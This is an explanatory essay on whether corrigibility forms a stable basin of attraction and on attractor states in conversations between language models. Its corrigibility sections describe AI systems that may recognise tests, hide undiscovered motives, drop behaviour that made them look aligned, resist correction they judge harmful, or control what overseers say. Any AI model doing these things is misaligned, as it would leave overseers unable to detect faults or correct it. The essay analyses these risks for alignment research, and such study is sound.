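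In general, the attractor is at d/c and exists only if d/c is below E. Its basin is every error below E. The no-drift claim requires d/c to be below E, and the self-repair claim requires E to be large. Neither implies that the error goes to zero, so an AI could stay in the basin and still settle at an unacceptable level of error.

### Many directions in which to drift

A large network has billions of weights, and learning can move it in countless directions. Critics of the basin claim argue that corrigibility would have to recover from drift in any of them. Suppose there were 10,000 directions, and drift in each had an independent 99.9% chance of being corrected. The chance that drift in all of them would be corrected is about 1 in 22,000.

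Defenders reply that the directions are not independent. In a bowl-shaped loss, gradient descent with small enough steps brings the weights back from every direction at once, because downhill always leads towards the bottom. In Christiano's argument, a single mechanism also covers every direction, because the overseer would want any drop in corrigibility fixed. They also object that the counting argument would make any lasting property of an AI improbable, including the dangerous properties that worry the critics.

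The critics reply that training keeps the loss low because developers can measure it, while nobody has a comparable measure of corrigibility, which depends partly on motives. The AI would therefore have to detect its own drift. Some changes could escape its notice, and others could weaken its wish to look for them or alter its idea of what correction means. Defenders expect an intelligent AI to choose its modifications carefully, but an AI also changes by learning, and it cannot foresee the effects of an insight it has not yet had.

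The basin claim can still hold if an AI could drift in many directions, because one mechanism can correct drift in many directions. But this mechanism is the AI's monitoring of itself, and the argument includes no estimate of how reliable that monitoring is.

### The overseers are part of the system

Another objection is that the AI does not move towards corrigibility by itself, because in Harms's account its creators modify it. Defenders can answer that the AI contributes by reporting faults and asking about unclear cases. Both descriptions are compatible with a basin, but the basin then belongs to the system made up of the AI and its overseers. The state of that system includes what the overseers know, what tools they have and what they want.

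In the toy model, c therefore depends partly on people. If the AI's work becomes harder to understand, its overseers will find a smaller share of its errors. With d = 0.02 and E = 0.5, the attractor disappears once c falls to 0.04. Overseers can also train the AI away from corrigibility, for example by rewarding slightly flattering answers more than frank ones.

### Errors that tests do not reveal

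The "misleading gloss" post accepts that engineers and a cooperative AI can fix the faults they find, but argues that they will soon run out of visible faults while the most important ones remain. The author compares AI developers to a shipbuilder who can test a new design only on a lake, but must promise that the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Tests on the lake reveal leaks but not how a storm will affect rusted bolts, so the builder has to work that out from an understanding of waves and materials.

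According to the author, AI developers have no comparable understanding. They test an AI while it has little control over its situation and has thought little about improving itself. Later, the same AI may have run ten large research projects and redesigned parts of itself. By then it may have examined and dropped the habits that made it look well behaved. Or it may defer only while it thinks its overseers know more than it does. Training against each observed failure can remove the behaviour without removing its cause.

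Suppose that in the toy model, 0.005 of the 0.02 error added in each round is error that tests don't detect and corrections don't remove. The visible error settles at 0.075, and from then on every test gives the same reassuring result. The hidden error keeps growing, and after about 85 rounds the total error reaches the limit of 0.5.

The post also considers the reply that every fault developers fix improves the odds. The author agrees, but expects the gains to run out quickly. Other replies are that developers could keep testing the AI as it gains power, or read its written reasoning. The author answers that a capable AI can recognise a test, and that it cannot write about a motive it has not yet discovered in itself.

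A commenter suggested a middle case, in which the AI begins to notice a problem and reports it while it still wants to help. The author conceded that this could happen but thought most such realisations would come too suddenly. Others pointed out that people often keep habits long after they stop endorsing them, and tend to leave a religion in stages. The author agreed that the religious comparison was decent, with the overseers in the pastor's role.

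The author concludes that this route is "near guaranteed to fail". The author reached that estimate by imagining faults in hypothetical designs and judging how plausible each one is, and admits that this method could be biased in either direction. The two sides disagree mainly about whether corrections reach the causes of bad behaviour, though both would expect good test results at first.

### Is there a basin around human values?

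Even a perfectly corrigible AI moves only towards what its overseers want. In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, Wei Dai (2022) argues that overseers can be wrong about their own values. They may give too much weight to a current ideology, avoid arguments against their moral beliefs, or make innocent mistakes about new technology. The overseers and the AI then together form an agent with distorted values.

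Dai argues, against Christiano, that a corrigible AI seems to be safe only if human values have a broad basin of their own, so that people and AI together eventually correct the distortion. But if human values do have such a basin, an AI that has learned them only approximately could rely on it too, and corrigibility would lose much of its advantage.

One commenter replied that the basin is probably thin in some directions and thick in others. A process that reasons about values carefully enough might remove mistakes faster than it adds them. Dai doubted that humanity would be so careful, and gave three as a generous estimate of the number of people working full-time on the relevant philosophy. Another commenter argued that corrigibility at least keeps mistakes from becoming permanent. Dai disagreed, because overseers who avoid counterarguments can make their mistakes permanent on their own.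 He suggested that if an AI explicitly learned the overseers' values, this avoidance might be easier to see.

There might also be several stable end points. People's opinions depend on the society they grow up in, which the AI helps to build, and their corrections shape the AI. A commenter asked whether a series of steps, each acceptable to the people of its time, could lead to a result that people today would rightly reject. Their extreme example is an AI that takes corrigibility to mean doing what humans say, and then controls what they say. Nobody corrects this AI, so it has reached a resting point. As with the line of equally good weights in the previous section, the starting point would determine where the process ends.

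### The update rule changes as the AI improves

A basin requires a fixed update rule, and this is the hardest condition for the corrigibility argument to meet, because each round of development changes the AI that helps with the next. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that an AI which revises its own improvement process may relax the criteria for accepting changes, or alter the safeguards themselves. Developers would then have to recheck earlier guarantees. The survey also cites proofs that certain agents preserve their goals through self-modification, but these are conditional results about idealised agents.

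Suppose that in the toy model d starts at 0.02 and grows by 5% a round, because a more capable AI changes more each time. With c = 0.2, E = 0.5 and no error at the start, the error stays below E for 37 rounds, during which the AI cooperates and each correction removes a fifth of the error. In round 38 the error passes E and correction stops. Someone who observed only the first 37 rounds would have seen a correctable AI with slowly rising error.

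Counting the AI's capability as part of its state restores a fixed rule, but capability keeps rising, so the system never comes to rest. Christiano's own image fits this better than a basin does. He compares the AI to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, rather than on a balance beam from which they could fall at any moment. The walls push the walker back towards the middle, but the walker keeps moving forward. This is a coherent mathematical idea, but it requires more than a basin at today's level of capability, because the walls have to continue at levels that nobody has yet observed.

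The claim also needs a measure of distance. Two AI systems may be almost equally corrigible in their behavior but differ so much in design that no series of small changes would turn one into the other. Making an almost corrigible system corrigible could then take a complete redesign, and the resulting system might be outside the basin.

### Experiments with models that edit their own instructions

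The nearest experiments let models rewrite their own instructions. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models tools for editing their system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Every run started from an empty prompt. The model drafted a new version, tried it in test conversations, and then either adopted it or declared itself finished. The model's goal was to improve itself in some runs and to make itself happier in others, and in the rest it had no set goal. Each model did each task three times, for 54 runs in all.

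Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared themselves finished in all 18 of their runs, usually within a few rounds. GPT-4o did so in only one of its nine runs, and when Stroganov extended one of them, it was still making changes after 101 rounds. Honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in the prompts of all six models and persisted through repeated editing. Other features were less durable. In a run where GPT-4o was trying to become happier, by round 10 its prompt no longer mentioned being an AI.

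Whether GPT-4o was drifting depends on the measure of distance. Typically, only about half of the distinct words in two successive prompts appeared in both. But Stroganov also compared answers written under the old and new prompts for 20 of GPT-4o's changes, and a model acting as judge showed no reliable preference in any of them. The wording kept changing, apparently without affecting the quality of the answers. GPT-5.1's changes led to a worse answer in eight of 18 comparisons and a better one in three, and GPT-5.1 did not detect the decline.

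These runs provide little evidence about corrigibility, because no human overseer corrected anything. The main difficulty for the basin claim is that it has to hold while the AI itself changes, but in these runs only the prompt changed, and a model with the same weights judged every edit. All runs also began with an empty prompt, so they cannot show whether a model would repair bad instructions.

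*What Happens When AI Aligns Itself?* (Naam, 2026) describes a test in which models edited the documents that define their guiding principles. Every model added rules to be more honest, to protect people from harm more diligently, and to put the wellbeing of users and society above that of the company that created it. Many people would welcome these edits, but the rule about the company does not require a model to accept correction. If the company is also the overseer, the rule could give the model a reason to resist a correction that it thinks would harm society.

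*Is Friendly AI an Attractor?* reports what 22 models from five developers said about possible changes to themselves. All of them rejected clearly harmful changes, such as becoming deceptive. Anthropic's models strongly preferred aligned traits, with correlations of 0.62 to 0.72, while Grok 4.1's correlation was 0.037, indistinguishable from zero. The author infers that alignment is a target developers train for rather than an attractor models would find on their own. The study measured stated preferences, not how models change over time, but the differences between developers are evidence against any claim that AI systems in general sit in such a basin.

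CAST has had even less testing. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Harms about it, reports that essentially no benchmarks, training runs or papers have implemented it. Researchers could test for a basin directly by reducing a model's corrigibility by known amounts, letting the model and its overseers attempt repairs over several rounds, and measuring the remaining error after each round. The starting points from which the model recovered would show the extent of its basin, and repeating the test on more capable models would show whether the basin shrinks as capability increases.

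## Attractor states in conversations between language models

Long conversations between language models often end in the same theme or style, which researchers call an attractor state. In the best-known example, copies of Anthropic's model Claude talked to each other and ended up exchanging spiritual poetry and emoji. Most of the evidence comes from self-play, in which two copies of one model take turns replying without a human. Self-play takes few resources to repeat, and its state and update rule are easier to identify than those of a system made up of an AI and its overseers.

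### What the mathematics allows

A language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary from the text in its context window, and a sampling procedure picks one. As long as the weights and settings stay fixed, the state is that text, including any instructions and labels showing who wrote what, and the update rule is the choice of the next token.

Suppose the model sees only the last W tokens and always picks the most likely next one. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^W possible windows of text, so a long enough run must return to an earlier window, and from then on it repeats exactly. Each window leads to just one such cycle, so exact basins exist. For example, if the only tokens are a and b and the model always repeats the last one, windows that end in a lead to endless a's, and windows that end in b lead to endless b's. We can't tell from this how soon the repetition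 begins, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible windows.

Chatbots usually pick tokens at random, according to their probabilities. If every token always has some chance, any window can follow any other within W steps, because the model might write out the second window token by token. The theory of random processes then guarantees a single long-run distribution. Over a long enough run, the share of time spent in each window is the same wherever the run started, so there are no separate basins, only metastable regions. If the letter rule goes wrong 1% of the time, for example, half the letters in the long run are "a", whatever the first letter was. But about three-quarters of the runs that start with "a" contain no "b" in the next 30 letters, so a short experiment would seem to show two attractors.

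This argument has exceptions. Most experiments keep the whole transcript, which grows at every step, so no state recurs. For example, if a text begins "ab" and grows by copying a randomly chosen earlier letter, either letter can always come next. But the share of a's settles at a different value in each run, anywhere between 0 and 1, because early random choices have a lasting effect on later ones. Many sampling procedures also exclude unlikely tokens, which can make some regions unreachable from others. Some conversations can also end. If the chance of ending at each step never falls below some minimum above zero, every run eventually ends, and the ending is the only attractor.

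### Loops that repeat word for word

The simplest loops behave most like the attractors described in the mathematics. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) describes an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2025; not the group that simulated rotating cylinders) in which a model paraphrased a text, then paraphrased the paraphrase, and so on. The results settled into two-step limit cycles, with the text alternating between two versions. Wang and colleagues attribute this to next-token prediction reinforcing itself. Tacheny (2026) replaced paraphrasing with negation and found that the wording of the prompt strongly affected whether the texts converged or kept changing.

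Two-step cycles also appear in conversation. The LessWrong post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* reports self-play with OLMo, an open model whose developers publish versions from different stages of training. With one version from late in the first stage of fine-tuning, every conversation ended in an exchange of the same paragraphs, repeated word for word. Conversations were varied after the next stage, so the loop depended on how far training had gone.

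A commenter on the post tested windows of different lengths by feeding the small model SmolLM-135M its own output for 100,000 tokens, with the same amount of randomness throughout. With a window of 64 tokens, the text kept escaping from repetition. With 256 tokens, it had collapsed into almost pure repetition by token 15,000 and never recovered. With 128 tokens, it stayed at an intermediate level of repetition for about 45,000 tokens before collapsing further. That intermediate level was metastable, and someone looking at a shorter run could have mistaken it for the final state.

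### "Spiritual bliss" and what replaced it

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which describes how the company tested the models, introduced the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. Anthropic's researchers connected two copies of Opus 4 and gave them open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank space that stood for silence. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, about 96 times on average. Use of spiral emoji varied more, with 2,725 in one transcript but none in 83.5% of them.

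When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about 7 turns. By then they had usually discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but had not reached the spiritual stage. The bliss state therefore appeared when the experiment kept conversations going after the models would have stopped.

Anthropic also saw the state in automated safety tests that gave the model a task or role, sometimes a harmful one. About 13% of these conversations reached it within 50 turns, including one that began with plans for a criminal network and ended in Buddhist vocabulary. Conversations that start very differently can therefore end in the same state.

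Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview compares several generations of models in the same kind of self-play. According to *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an outside summary of the card, each model had 200 conversations of 30 turns, with the opening prompt worded in different ways. Claude Opus 4.1 ended 32% of its conversations in spiritual bliss, but no model from the 4.5 generation onwards ended any that way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended 66% and 57% of theirs by exchanging single emoji. In 55% of its conversations, Mythos Preview remained coherent but kept returning to the subject of being unable to finish.

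How common an attractor state appears to be depends partly on how researchers define their categories. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* reports that consciousness was the main topic in only about 35% of Opus 4's conversations. The 90–100% figure in the earlier card also included conversations about self-awareness and the nature of the models' existence.

### The same model in a different setup

In *Did Claude Lose Religion, or Did Anthropic's Tests Miss It?*, Korpman (2026) reports that Anthropic kept running its self-play test up to Claude Fable 5.1, but argues that the test covers only one of the settings in which spiritual content can appear. Claude Opus 4.5 produced spiritual content in 5% of conversations between two copies, but in 98% of monologues, where a single copy keeps writing. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 showed similar increases. In later models the content largely disappeared from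 monologues too, falling to 12.5% for Opus 4.7 and 3.5% for Opus 4.8, but Korpman could often bring it back with other formats, such as a menu of topics.

Opus 4.5 has the same weights in both settings, but the update rule differs because the model continues its own text in a monologue and answers messages labelled as someone else's in a conversation. An attractor state therefore depends on both the model and the setup. The 2026 card shows that bliss disappeared from one kind of self-play, but not that it disappeared from Claude altogether.

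Other changes of setup have had smaller effects. *models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes 30-turn conversations by a wide range of models, started from five open-ended prompts. GPT-5.2 drifted into designing systems and protocols, and Grok 4.1 Fast into cosmic word salad. The author then instructed GPT-5.2 to avoid its usual habits, but by turn 22 it had produced a branching decision system. When the author also told it to talk about climbing, it stayed on the subject in all three runs but discussed it in the style of an engineer diagnosing faults.

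In one test, Anthropic sent Mythos Preview only the word "hi", turn after turn. After about seven confused turns, the model typically started a serial story or some other game and developed it for 50 to 100 turns. Eventually its replies shrank to one or two emoji or a "hi".

### Do these endings have basins?

Researchers can look for a basin by starting conversations from many different texts, disturbing a settled conversation to see whether it returns to the same state, or running it longer to see whether it stays there. Anthropic's self-play tests varied only the wording of an open-ended prompt, so the starting points were much alike, and the runs stopped at 30 turns. The safety tests covered a wider range of starting points but ended by turn 50. The card doesn't describe disturbing a settled conversation in either set of tests.

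Ko and Geiping started conversations in more varied ways. Their main comparison covers seven models and 20 controversial topics. In each 20-turn debate, one copy of a model argued for a statement and another copy argued against it. They converted every reply into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracted the average for the topic. Replies from all the models began in a shared region and then drifted towards a different region for each model. The pattern remained when both copies had neutral roles, and selected debates ended in similar regions when repeated with three random seeds.

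Ko and Geiping call the regions where these conversations end "attractor-like basins", but a basin is a set of starting points. Each region also belongs to a different model, and so to a different update rule. The experiment shows that different rules lead to different regions, but not that one model has two destinations with a boundary between the starting points that lead to each.

Their measure of separation is also weaker than it looks. For each model, they take the average squared distance between its final replies and those of the nearest other model, and divide it by the spread of the model's own final replies. They treat a score above 1 as evidence of separation, but by their definitions no score can fall below 1. This is because the average squared distance between two groups equals the sum of their spreads plus the squared distance between their centres. Two groups with identical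 distributions would score 2. The eight models in the comparison score from 1.50 to 4.08, and four of them score below 2. The repeated runs are better evidence that how a conversation ends depends on the model.

When two different models debated each other, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than in self-play. Claude Haiku moved about a quarter of the way towards its partner's usual region, while GPT-4.1 nano moved two-thirds of the way. Claude Haiku's partners also picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself. These pairings do not test whether a settled conversation returns to the same state after a disturbance, because the partner is part of the update rule from the start.

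Comments on *models have some pretty funny attractor states* suggest that conversations involving GPT-4o can settle into two different states. One commenter ran about 30 open-ended conversations between copies of GPT-4o, and most ended in repeated bullet points about some technology. Another paired an ordinary GPT-4o with a partner that had a mystical persona, and both ended up writing about stillness and sanctuary. But the partner kept its persona throughout, so the second setup differed from the first in its update rule as well as its starting point.

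Randomness alone can change how a run ends. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, fed GPT-4o mini its own output for 30 steps and sorted the final texts into clusters. Pairs of undisturbed runs with the same start ended in different clusters about 35% of the time. The start therefore determines only the probability of each ending. If a researcher changes the opening prompt and 40% of conversations end differently, most of those differences could be due to chance.

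Kaplanski also inserted text into runs and checked whether they returned to their original cluster. When the loop kept only the last 12,000 characters, a 400-token insertion left about 36% of runs outside their original cluster at the end. When it kept the full history, the figure was about 50%, rising to 75–80% for 1,500-token insertions. Memory length is part of the update rule, and a loop with a short memory usually drops the inserted text before the run ends, so an apparent return to an attractor may only mean that the text is no longer in the input. When Kaplanski extended some runs by another 50 steps, part of the pattern for large insertions faded, so conclusions can depend on when the experiment stops.

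### Why conversations converge

The best-known explanation is that small biases build up. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, Scott Alexander compares self-play to asking ChatGPT to reproduce an image hundreds of times, which ended in racial caricature. He suggests that a bias towards diversity, too slight to see in any single image, grew with each copy. Similarly, training Claude to be friendly, curious and open-minded may have made it "kind of a hippie", with a slight tendency to talk about consciousness and bliss. Alexander calls this "just a theory".

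A simple equation shows what the theory needs. Let x be the strength of a theme. Suppose that each reply carries over a share g of it from the previous reply and adds a small bias b:

x → gx + b.

If g is below 1, x settles at b/(1 − g). With b = 0.01, x settles at 0.1 if g is 0.9 and at 1 if g is 0.99, so the same bias is amplified ten or a hundred times, depending on how much of the previous reply's tone each reply keeps. A human user who keeps bringing in new material lowers g, which would explain why ordinary conversations seldom end this way.

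In *Claude Finds God*, a 2025 interview with the magazine Asterisk, Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish of Anthropic discussed the theory that each copy exaggerates the other. Bowman thought it about right. Fish was not surprised that two copies would go to an extreme, but was surprised that it was nearly always the same one. Clara Collier, one of the interviewers, raised a harder problem. The theory implies that the conversation should keep getting more manic, but in long runs it calms down. Fish agreed that the conversations go through distinct phases, from coherent discussion to speculation, then manic bliss, then near-silence.

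The equation above cannot produce such a sequence, since x rises towards its limit and never turns back, so at least one other quantity must be changing. Bowman says that when the copies have a subject to discuss, they reach a natural stopping point, become grateful for the conversation, and then move into bliss. This suggests that the other quantity may be how much the copies have left to say. That would fit Opus 4's early endings when it could stop, Mythos Preview's circular talk about being unable to finish, and the farewell loops in the final OLMo models. If so, many models run out of things to say, and their biases determine how they fill the remaining turns.

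*models have some pretty funny attractor states* proposes another cause. Long self-play may take the text so far from the model's training examples that the effects of fine-tuning wear off and the model falls back into the repetition typical of an untuned model. The verbatim loops in OLMo are consistent with this, but Mythos Preview's coherent endings are not. Korpman found that Opus 4.5 produced spiritual content in nearly every monologue but hardly any conversations. This is a problem for the theory of small biases, because it is unclear why that would happen if two copies reinforce each other's tendencies.

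### A formula for harmful turns

Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, try to predict when a model's output will turn harmful. They use the model's activations, as the studies of attractors inside models do. They average the activations for six desirable phrases, such as "The Earth is round", to get a list of numbers, B, and do the same for six undesirable phrases to get D. C is the average for the conversation so far. They measure the overlap between two lists with the dot product, which multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results.

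If C·D is greater than C·B, the formula predicts undesirable output at once. Otherwise, if B·D is greater than B·B, it predicts a turn after

n* = [C·(D − B)] / [B·(B − D)] × exp(B·(C − B))

desirable sentences or phrases. If B·D is less than B·B, the desirable output is stable and the turn never comes. This last condition depends heavily on the size of the numbers. If B and D had the same length as vectors, B·D could never exceed B·B, and a response that began well would never turn.

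Johnson and Huo tested three questions, including "Is the Earth flat?", on seven models with 124 million to 12 billion weights. In 19 of 21 cases, the formula correctly predicted whether undesirable content would appear immediately or later. This tests only the order of events, which is much easier to predict than n* itself. They compare the result with a coin toss, but always guessing the more common outcome might also do better than a coin toss.

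Johnson and Huo also analysed 207,443 chatbot replies from the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm. The share of harmful content earlier in a conversation was the strongest predictor of a harmful reply, with an odds ratio of 4.7, while the length of the conversation made no difference. Harmful content therefore tends to persist. As Johnson and Huo acknowledge, this analysis used labels attached to the messages rather than B and D, so it does not test the geometry behind the formula. A user who keeps returning to the same delusion could also produce part of the pattern. B and D, which Johnson and Huo call basins, are each an average over a few phrases. To find a basin, they would have to show which starting points lead to harmful conversations, and whether those conversations return to harmful content after someone steers them away from it.
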